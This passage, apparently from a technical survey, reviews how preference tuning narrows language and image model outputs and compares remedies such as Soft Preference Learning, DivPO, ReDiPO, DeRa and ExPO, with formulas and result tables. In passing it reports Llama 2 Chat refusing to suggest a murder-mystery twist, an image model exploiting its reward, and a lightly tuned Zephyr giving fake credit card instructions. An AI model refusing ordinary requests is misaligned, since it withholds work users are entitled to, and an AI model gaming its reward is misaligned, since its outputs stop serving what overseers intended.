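DPO greatly improved the news summaries, so skipping it there would have been a bad choice. For Reddit summaries, it reduced variety without making the answers better. For stories, it made little difference because SFT had already removed 49 points of variety. A developer who wants more varied fiction from a model like this should work on the SFT data first.

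A single model usually has to handle all of these tasks, so any one DPO setting will be too heavy for some and too light for others. The table also only compares the full DPO stage with no DPO, so it can't show whether half the steps or half the data would have kept most of the quality and more of the variety.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Other researchers have changed the target of tuning rather than its strength. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, begin with how tuning handles disagreement among people. In the standard reward model, if 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or log 4. Putting that gap into the ratio formula gives odds of 4^(1/β) in favour of A, if the reference model gives both answers the same probability. With a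 β of 0.1, the odds are about a million to one, so the answer that 20 per cent of people prefer almost disappears from the output.

Raising β to 1 would bring the odds back to 4 to 1, but it would also pull the model closer to the reference model. The reason is that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H( π, π_ref ) − H( π )

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Standard tuning gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, written here as γ:

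maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + γ · H( π ) − β · H( π, π_ref )

The optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(β/γ) · exp( r(x, y) / γ ). An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives A only 10 per cent of the time and B the other 90:

| Method | Weight on entropy | Weight on closeness to the reference | How often the ideal model gives A |
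|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 1 | 0.1 | 76% |

With a large β, standard tuning brings back the minority answer but also the reference model's bias towards that answer. Soft Preference Learning comes close to matching the real split of opinion.

The split suggests another possible reason for Kirk and colleagues' result. If training raised the output's likelihood under the reference model more reliably than it raised entropy, a larger β would concentrate the output on the reference model's most likely text, which could reduce both variety and quality. This is speculation, and their experiment did not separate the two effects.

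The ratio γ/β acts like a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. Changing it doesn't alter the ranking of complete answers, so the best ones remain the most likely. In one example, a DPO model's story about a doctor broke down into random symbols and scraps of code at a token-level temperature of 1.4, while a Soft Preference Learning model with a ratio of 2 wrote a readable story.

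Slocum and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct for 5,000 steps on human preferences between chatbot answers. The method gave a better balance of quality and variety than DPO with a raised temperature. According to their presentation slides, this also held against DPO combined with common sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. On difficult maths problems, 30 to 40 per cent of the DPO model's attempts were duplicates. The model trained with the new method produced more varied reasoning and solved more problems over repeated attempts. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions also matched its accuracy more closely.

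Values of γ between β and 1 gave the best results. At higher values quality began to fall, perhaps because some disagreement in the data is random error. Annotators disagreed about 37 per cent of the time, and favouring the majority helps to filter out mistakes. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how to avoid a further loss of variety but provides little evidence about the loss from earlier stages.

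### Rewarding all good answers equally

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that pass it, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor, z. Every other good answer then receives this reward in place of its own:

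new r(y) = r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The second term gives rarer answers a bonus that exactly cancels the reference model's preference for common ones. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum gives every good answer the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp( r(z) / β ), so all of them become equally likely. If a correct method is 15 times rarer than the anchor and β is 0.1, its bonus is about 0.27.

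In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned to give both almost equally often in many MARA runs. The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, on real user prompts and tested it on creative questions. The better of two MARA versions averaged 4.6 functionally different answers per prompt, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and 4.0 for the starting model. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the gain is modest. MARA also scored higher with a reward model not used in training.

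Semantic diversity, though, fell from 0.22 in the starting model to 0.19 after either MARA or standard training. On a drug-design task, MARA found about 4 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than the usual method, but it did not consistently increase the broader variety of their structures.

The method also relies heavily on the reward model. The rarest answers that pass the threshold get the largest bonus, even if they pass only because of a reward-model error.

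### Choosing different preference pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues keep the DPO algorithm, with β at 0.1, but change the pairs it learns from. Ordinary DPO often compares the highest-scoring answer in a sample with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, splits the sample into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then uses the most unusual answer from the first as the chosen answer and the most typical answer from the second as the rejected answer. The model learns to prefer good answers that it would rarely give.

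*Diverse Preference Optimization* tests its training method, DivPO, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to generate random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. After DivPO, these details were up to 30 per cent more diverse than in the original model, and up to 46 per cent more diverse than after equivalent DPO training. In a separate story task, diversity rose by 75 per cent while the win rate stayed similar to that of standard methods.

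The test with random people used the same single prompt for training and evaluation, so it can't show whether the model would become more varied on other prompts. A later comparison suggests it might not. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) trained three models with their own version of DivPO on general open-ended prompts and tested them on a separate benchmark. None of the three became noticeably more varied.

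Samuel and colleagues argue that DivPO can choose only among answers that the tuned model still gives. When they asked a tuned Qwen3-4B for a monster for an underground game world, all ten answers described a ghostly child. Favouring the most unusual of these would not produce a different kind of monster.

### Restoring answers from the base model

Their own method, ReDiPO, takes the missing answers from the base model. For each prompt, it samples 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the tuned model. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping the idea behind each one. After filters remove unsafe and low-quality answers, the method pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks the one that differs more from the rest as preferred. Ordinary DPO on these pairs then trains the tuned model to give less repetitive answers.

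The team used 5,535 prompts, and no training run took more than about five hours on a single GPU. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts the functionally different answers in repeated samples from the same prompt:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Further DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

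ReDiPO recovered more than half of the gap in variety between the tuned model and the base model in all three cases. It used an extra round of preference tuning, so a developer may not need lighter tuning to get varied answers if the preference pairs reward variety. Prompting the tuned models for diverse answers worked much less well.

The loss in quality was small but uneven. Llama's IFEval score fell from 74 to 68 per cent, and Qwen's score on a conversation test fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10. Most of the other quality scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Harmful requests succeeded slightly less often, although the differences were within the margins of error. The table shows results from single training runs, and the NoveltyBench score counts different answers regardless of their quality.

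DDPO, a method that gives more weight to unusual preferred answers during training, produced more variety than ReDiPO but weakened safety more. On Qwen3-4B, DDPO reached 6.8 different answers, against 5.9 for ReDiPO trained on prompts from the same source. Harmful requests succeeded 30 per cent of the time after DDPO, 8 per cent after ReDiPO, and 4 per cent with the original tuned model.

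## Can the strength of tuning be set after training?

A developer who has a tuned model and its reference model can imitate lighter or heavier tuning by changing how much weight each one gets during generation. This usually approximates lighter tuning closely but is less reliable for much heavier tuning. Amplifying a lightly tuned model should narrow its output in the same way as tuning it more heavily, so the method does not preserve variety by itself.

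### How the reward cancels

Liu and colleagues call their method decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. It starts from the formula for the optimum. If π_β stands for the ideal model at a penalty of β, rearranging that formula gives:

exp( r(x, y) / β ) = Z(x) · π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two models therefore determines its reward, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt.

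Now suppose the developer wants the model that a penalty of β/λ would have produced. Replacing β with β/λ in the original formula raises the exponential to the power λ. Substituting the ratio above for the exponential gives:

π_β/λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [ π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]^λ = π_ref(y | x)^(1 − λ) · π_β(y | x)^λ

The formula no longer contains the reward or Z(x), which drops out because it multiplies every answer equally. The result is a geometric mixture, which raises each model's probability to a power and multiplies the two results. Models tuned at different values of β are therefore all mixtures of the same two models and differ only in λ. If β was 0.1 in training, setting λ to 0.5 simulates a β of 0.2, which is lighter tuning, and setting λ to 2 simulates a β of 0.05, which is heavier.

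This formula applies to complete answers and, like the optimum itself, needs a sum that nobody can compute, so DeRa applies it to one token at a time. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant, and taking logarithms turns powers into multiples and products into sums. The mixture therefore becomes a weighted sum of logits:

next-token probabilities = softmax( λ · tuned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits )

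Both models read each chosen token before they compute their next logits.

Suppose there are three possible continuations. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. For a λ of 0.5, multiply each pair of probabilities and take the square root, which gives about 0.67, 0.15 and 0.06. Dividing by their sum, 0.89, gives the second row of this table:

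| λ | First | Second | Third | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An entropy of 1.03 nats is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely continuations. The equivalent number is 2.0 at a λ of 0.5 and 1.1 at a λ of 2.

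When λ is between 0 and 1, a geometric mixture keeps a token rare if either model gives it a probability near zero. This helps to exclude nonsense that the reference model might write, but it also limits how much lost variety DeRa can restore. If tuning has cut the probability of a good continuation from 20 per cent to one in a million, a λ of 0.5 raises it to less than 0.1 per cent.

### What the per-token version leaves out

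Working token by token ignores the answers that each token can lead to. Suppose the reference model starts half its answers with "Yes" and half with "No". The "Yes" answers all end the same way, while half of the "No" answers end well and half badly. Tuning removes the bad endings but leaves the split between "Yes" and "No" unchanged.

At a λ of 2, the exact formula gives "No" answers a probability of 67 per cent, because tuning made the good "No" answers twice as likely and the formula squares that ratio. DeRa gives "No" answers 50 per cent, because both models give "Yes" and "No" equal probabilities at the first token and combining their logits leaves those probabilities unchanged. Using the exact formula would require considering every possible ending before choosing the first word.

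A second approximation is the derivation's assumption that the tuned model has reached the optimum for its β. The experiments described above showed that training can miss this optimum.

### How closely it matches retraining

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at each value of β. Their first test used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, and rewarded news summaries only for a length between 40 and 50. Across a range of λ, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of summary length. The summaries got worse as the reward rose, as one would expect when length is the only target.

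The second test used Reddit summaries, a learned reward model and T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters. DeRa used one model tuned with a β of 0.1 to approximate tuning at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates generally followed those of the retrained models, even at a λ of 10. Both methods produced better summaries with a λ above 1, which showed that the original tuning had been too light.

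When the team repeated the test with DPO, also at a β of 0.1, DeRa's results favored lighter tuning instead. The best β therefore depended on the training algorithm, even on the same task. DeRa also matched the retrained models less closely on another measure, how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected, and the gap grew as λ increased.

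The results of the hallucination test were examples rather than scores. A version of PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy as natural prose without adding new claims. At a λ of 0.011, it added a point about low-income borrowers to a debate on student debt. At a λ of 2, it kept to the given arguments, but at 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. When asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10, it still gave a warning, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence.

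The formula suggests why a large λ produces gibberish. Suppose tuning raises a stray token's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, and a sensible token's from 50 to 60 per cent. At a λ of 10, the stray token's tenfold increase becomes a factor of ten billion, making it about 3,000 times as likely as the sensible one. A large λ can therefore turn an error too small to notice in the tuned model into the most likely output.

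### A case for lighter tuning

The Zephyr experiments also produced some of the best evidence that a larger β can help. DeRa showed that the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed near its peak when λ fell from 1 to 0.5. Liu and colleagues then retrained the model at the matching β of 0.2:

| Zephyr-7B version | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GSM8K (school maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
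| SFT only | – | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |

Doubling β recovered nearly three-quarters of the maths performance that DPO had removed, but slightly reduced performance in conversation and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The maths scores come from retrained models, so they are direct evidence for lighter tuning but support DeRa only as a way to find the right strength. Part of the original drop may be due to the test format, which did not use the chat layout the model had learned. None of these experiments measured variety.

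### Stronger settings and cheaper versions

Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested DeRa on newer models in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025). They trained each base model on example conversations, applied DPO, and then used DeRa with a λ of 2. The table compares DeRa with the DPO model on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

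| Base model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DeRa | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

Amplification clearly helped the two larger models. The results for the two smaller ones are harder to trust, because the paper lists the same AlpacaEval scores for both models, one score with the length correction and one without. One of the pairs may be a copying error. On Arena-Hard, amplification helped the 3-billion-parameter model and hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

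DeRa runs two models for every answer, so Zhu and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the computation. The first trains the reference model to imitate the mixture at a chosen strength, so that only one model has to run. They tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The tuned model was a version of it that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and more concise. After only 200 training steps at λ = 1.5, the new model matched the tuned one on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and used slightly fewer tokens. At λ = 10, it used about half as many tokens as the original model and was still slightly more accurate on average, but it lost most of the gain in accuracy seen at 1.5.

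The second method keeps λ adjustable. It copies the model's bottom layer, trains only the copy, runs the text through both versions, and mixes the resulting logits. This reduces the memory needed for weights, but generation is still slower than with an ordinary model. On Qwen2.5 7B, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 improved the adapted model's first replies but lowered its score on follow-up questions from 7.5 to 5.6 out of 10. DeRa scored 8.3 on those follow-ups at a λ of 2, so the drop seems to come from the adapter rather than from amplification in general.

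### Mixing weights instead of logits

A developer can also combine the models before generation starts by mixing their weights. If θ stands for all of a model's weights, the new model is:

θ_new = θ_ref + k · ( θ_tuned − θ_ref )

Setting k to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the tuned model, and values in between interpolate between their weights. The result is one ordinary model, so generation has no extra overhead. Because this method changes the weights, it is not strictly inference-time steering, but it needs no further training.

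Half of a weight change may not produce half of its effect, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023) relies on linear mode connectivity, the empirical finding that models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually still work when their weights are averaged. If tuning moves the weights only slightly, the logits change roughly in proportion, so mixing weights gives nearly the same result as mixing logits.

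Preference tuning seems to change a model's weights only slightly. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the weights of a Zephyr SFT model were about 28 times closer to those of its DPO version than to those of the base model. When they interpolated between SFT models and their preference-tuned versions, reward scores rose steadily with the tuned model's share of the mix, k, and the answers stayed fluent. However, mixing weights is less accurate than mixing logits. Liu and colleagues tried both on Zephyr-7B and found that mixing weights gave lower scores on MT-Bench.

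Interpolation can also keep tuning light during training. When developers run RLHF in several rounds, they can start each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that starting from the final weights every time risks entropy collapse, in which the model's outputs vary too little for later rounds to improve it.

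### Light training followed by amplification

Values of k above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned model. Zheng and colleagues call this ExPO, and they used it to directly test one form of the proposal, in which a model is trained briefly and the result is then amplified. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with DPO for 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the usual 478 steps, and used the existing model for the full run. They used a reward model to choose the best k on 1,000 prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model scored 8.7 per cent.

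| Share of DPO steps | Win rate | Best k | Win rate after ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% |

After amplification, the model with a fifth of the training scored higher than the fully trained model, and slightly higher than the amplified version of the fully trained model. Training and the search for k together took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for full training.

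Zheng and colleagues suggest that models trained for longer learn more of the accidental patterns in the data. In their preference data, the chosen answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can raise its score partly by writing more. They tested this by training first on the pairs with the largest difference in length. At 10 and 20 per cent of the steps, these models earned higher rewards than normally trained ones, but ExPO then added almost nothing, and at 40 per cent it added nothing. More passes over the data or a higher learning rate also improved the model before ExPO but reduced the gain from applying it.

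This supports lighter tuning, because an early weight change may point in a better direction than a later one. However, amplification with ExPO still made answers longer. The average answer from the model trained for 20 per cent of the steps grew from 294 to 567 tokens. The length-corrected win rate adjusts for this, but users would still get answers almost twice as long.

ExPO also improved all twelve existing models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, by up to 4.5 percentage points on the length-corrected score. It failed when the original weight change was large. Extrapolating from a base model through its SFT version sometimes produced a model that could not end its answers, and Storm-7B, after three rounds of DPO, collapsed at a k of only 1.1. In most cases, ExPO also amplified the side effects of tuning, so where DPO had lowered maths scores, ExPO lowered them further.

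Zheng and colleagues showed that light training can be enough for quality, but they did not measure whether it keeps answers varied. A k of 3.5 moves the weights much further from the SFT model than the short training run did. If weight changes act roughly like changes to the logits, the amplified model's answers should also be less varied than the lightly trained model's.

### Why amplification alone saves no variety

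DeRa's formula makes this objection precise, because only the ratio β/λ affects the ideal distribution. A model tuned lightly with a β of 1 and amplified with a λ of 10 should therefore give the same answers as one tuned with a β of 0.1. In the earlier example, the mixture at a λ of 0.5 can serve as the lightly tuned model, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.07. Amplifying it with a λ of 2 exactly restores the heavily tuned model's probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.38 nats again. *ThinkBrake* (2025) likewise describes methods that shift logits as a way to pursue the RLHF objective during decoding. Steering that aims at the same target as training should therefore lose the same variety.

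The objection is about ideal models, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that real training can collapse onto one of two answers with equal rewards. Steering a reference model with the reward itself might avoid that error. DeRa keeps the error because it infers the reward from the tuned model. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers 50 per cent each, and training has raised one to 99 per cent. The optimum is an even split at any β. At a λ of 0.5, DeRa would still give the favoured answer about 91 per cent of the time, as if that answer had earned a higher reward.

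The objection also assumes a single strength for every prompt. Suppose an assistant answers equal numbers of medical questions and story requests, and each has the three continuations in the example. If λ is 1 for every prompt, the entropy is 0.38 nats for both. If λ is 2 for the medical questions and 0.5 for the stories, the entropies are 0.08 and 0.71 nats. The average is almost unchanged, but nearly all of the variety is in the stories, where users are more likely to want it.

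The Zephyr results suggest that choosing the strength by task could improve accuracy as well, since the lighter version was much better at maths and slightly worse at conversation. A developer could also train one model with a different β for each kind of prompt. Steering has the advantage of letting the developer or user choose the strength after training, but something still has to identify the kind of prompt.

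Steering can also be selective within an answer. ThinkBrake gives a bonus only to the token that ends a model's reasoning, so the model stops sooner. The bonus leaves the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged at that step, whereas a larger λ would sharpen every choice.

### The same trade-off in image generators

Image generators provide a second test because their developers have adjusted strength during generation for years. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the predictions:

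guided prediction = g · (prediction with prompt) + (1 − g) · (prediction without prompt)

DeRa uses the same weighted sum for logits. Image generators normally set the guidance strength g above 1, which corresponds to amplification.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the method and tested it at many strengths, generating 50,000 images at each. Stronger guidance made individual images look better but made the set less varied. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Its method, DivIn, chooses more varied starting noise and raised variety at every guidance weight tested. A developer may therefore be able to recover some variety by changing the starting noise, without weakening the steering.

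Preference tuning narrows image generators as well. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compared the image model FLUX.1 Dev with versions tuned by reinforcement learning on a reward model called HPS. They wrote 3,200 prompts that asked for specific faces, styles, layouts or lighting, and measured how much of the requested range each model could produce:

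| Model | HPS reward | Range of styles | Range of tones | Accuracy on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

GenEval checks whether a picture matches its prompt. The two standard methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, achieved the highest rewards but reduced variety and accuracy. Models tuned with them tended to produce nearly identical faces and to fail to follow requests for dark or black-and-white pictures. Because the prompts called for different pictures, these scores are closer to measures of across-input diversity and in-context steerability than of variety among pictures for one prompt.

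D²-Align, the team's own method, corrects the reward instead of weakening it. HPS gives glossy pictures higher scores, so the method first learns an adjustment to the reward model's representation of the prompt to offset such biases. It then tunes the image model on the corrected reward. The tuned model scored higher than the original FLUX on both reward and variety. Chen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits how far a model moves towards a biased reward but doesn't change the direction. The same criticism applies to λ. If people or reward models favour familiar text, a smaller λ weakens both that bias and the useful preferences.

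*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies realignment to diffusion models. At each step, a diffusion model draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution. The geometric mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread is also normal, with a mean of (1 − λ) times the reference mean plus λ times the tuned mean. The mixture at each step is therefore exact, but the method still ignores how each step affects later ones, as DeRa does with tokens.

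The team tuned the image model SDXL at six values of β, from 500 to 10,000, and compared DeRaDiff with the retrained models on 500 prompts. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5% on three automatic scores, PickScore, HPS and CLIP. PickScore and HPS predict human preference, and CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the retrained models scored almost the same as one another. Their PickScores ranged from 0.2308 to 0.2314 for values of β between 1,000 and 10,000. In the test that used the model with a β of 2,000 to imitate the three lighter settings, the unchanged model would have matched the retrained models' PickScores and CLIP scores about as well as DeRaDiff did. On HPS, DeRaDiff's error was nearly half that of the unchanged model.

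A harder test started from the model with a β of 500, which had exploited its reward and produced distorted pictures. With a λ of 0.25, DeRaDiff recovered much of the detail and style of a model trained with a β of 2,000, although Manujith and colleagues warn that some pictures do not match even when their scores do. When λ was above 1, matches became less accurate and artifacts appeared. Each training run took about 336 GPU hours, so DeRaDiff could greatly reduce the computation needed to find a good β. However, the comparison used quality scores and did not test whether DeRaDiff restored variety.

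*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) includes a method that changes the mixture of base and tuned models during generation. It relies mostly on the base model in the early steps, when many different pictures are still possible, and shifts towards the tuned model in the later steps, which move the emerging picture towards a nearby version with a high reward. This avoids the objection about a single strength because the tuned model has less influence over which kind of picture appears and more over how well it turns out. For text, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) switches between a base model and its tuned version token by token for a similar purpose.

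## Can steering replace preference tuning for helpfulness?

Steering can sometimes match preference tuning for short answers from models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the fairest comparison so far, a 7-billion-parameter model steered with a learned reward did about as well as the same model tuned with DPO on the same data. Prompting an untuned model works less well, and it has fallen further behind as developers' post-training has improved. DeRa and ExPO need a tuned version of the model they steer. The other steering methods can start from a base or SFT model, although several rely on another model trained on preferences.

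### How rarely base and tuned models disagree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of each token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and preceding text, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

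The models disagreed mostly on tokens that conveyed style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". They disagreed most often near the start of an answer, and they usually agreed on names and facts.

The two models' answers differ more than these percentages suggest. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have ranked a different token first at about 45 positions, and a single change from "cannot" to "can" could change the rest of the answer. The measurement also gives the base model the tuned model's preceding text at each position, so it doesn't show that the base model would have produced that text on its own.

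### Prompting a base model with three examples

A base model often responds to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example questions with carefully written answers. The answers open by engaging with the question, list numbered points where appropriate and end with a short summary. One of the questions is how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer sympathetically declines and suggests a better option.

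GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5:

| Base model | Question alone | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

URIAL scored higher in all three comparisons, but only the Llama models had been through RLHF. Vicuna 7B, another group's SFT version of Llama 2, scored 4.43, higher than URIAL on the same base model. Excessive caution also hurt the tuned models. Llama 2 70B Chat, for example, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Lin and colleagues say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need tuning.

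### Where prompted models fall short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. They compared nine base models with their tuned versions, and the tuned version had the higher average score every time. Four of the pairs show where the gap lies:

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
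|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.7 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of the two older models on first answers, and Lin and colleagues had used both of those models. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, URIAL's first-answer score barely changed, while the tuned model's rose by 1.6 points. The original result therefore depended as much on the post-training of 2023 as on prompting.

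Adding a second exchange to each of URIAL's single-exchange examples partly fixes the low follow-up scores. When Zhao and colleagues did this, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.3 to 6.4. Three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.7, still below the tuned version's 7.7. For first answers, extra examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Searching for the most useful examples brought the same base model to 7.8, against 8.3 for the tuned version. However, the search used MT-Bench scores to choose the examples, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

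Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same high-quality examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. The two methods did about equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning did much better on follow-ups. This is evidence for keeping at least some supervised fine-tuning.

URIAL's success also depends on the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.6 on first answers without any examples and 7.0 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1, URIAL's answers got worse, but the tuned model's quality held up. A developer who wants varied answers can't use the original settings, because they produce the same answer to a prompt every time.

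### Does the base model already contain the tuned model's answers?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured both quality and variety. They sampled five answers from versions of Llama 2 7B to each of 50 open-ended questions, at a temperature of 0.5:

| Version | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Word overlap between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.1 | 0.11 |
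| Base with URIAL | 4.3 | 0.24 |
| Chat | 4.9 | 0.34 |

URIAL's answers were less helpful than the chat model's but more varied, with less overlap in wording. The difference in overlap is hard to interpret because the chat model's answers were about twice as long, and longer answers have more chances to share words.

Longer answers can also contain more points of view. On 434 controversial questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Information that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to come from unhelpful ones. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning combines the variety found across several answers into one. This helps someone who asks whether a disputed claim is true, but not someone who wants ten story ideas, since a single story can't combine them all.

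Another experiment tested whether prompting could make a base model reproduce the chat model's answers. The closest match came from including a GPT-4 summary of the chat model's answer in the prompt. The best of five attempts had an overlap of 0.33 with that answer, nearly the same as the 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. A base model can therefore write such an answer when told what to include, but a user would not have the summary.

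These results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets good performance out of a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, much shorter programs could reach the same strong performance after post-training. This fits Lake and colleagues' finding that the base model needed a great deal of extra information to match what the chat model did with the question alone.

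Tuning can also teach new behaviour. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good SFT examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning held close to the reference model may only amplify behaviour the model already has. If so, it should be easier to replace a light preference stage with steering than to replace SFT.

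### Amplifying an instruction

A developer can make a prompt more forceful by amplifying its effect on each token. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, run the same model with and without an instruction such as a request to be helpful, and combine the two sets of log-probabilities:

new score = log P₂ + k · a · ( log P₂ − log P₁ )

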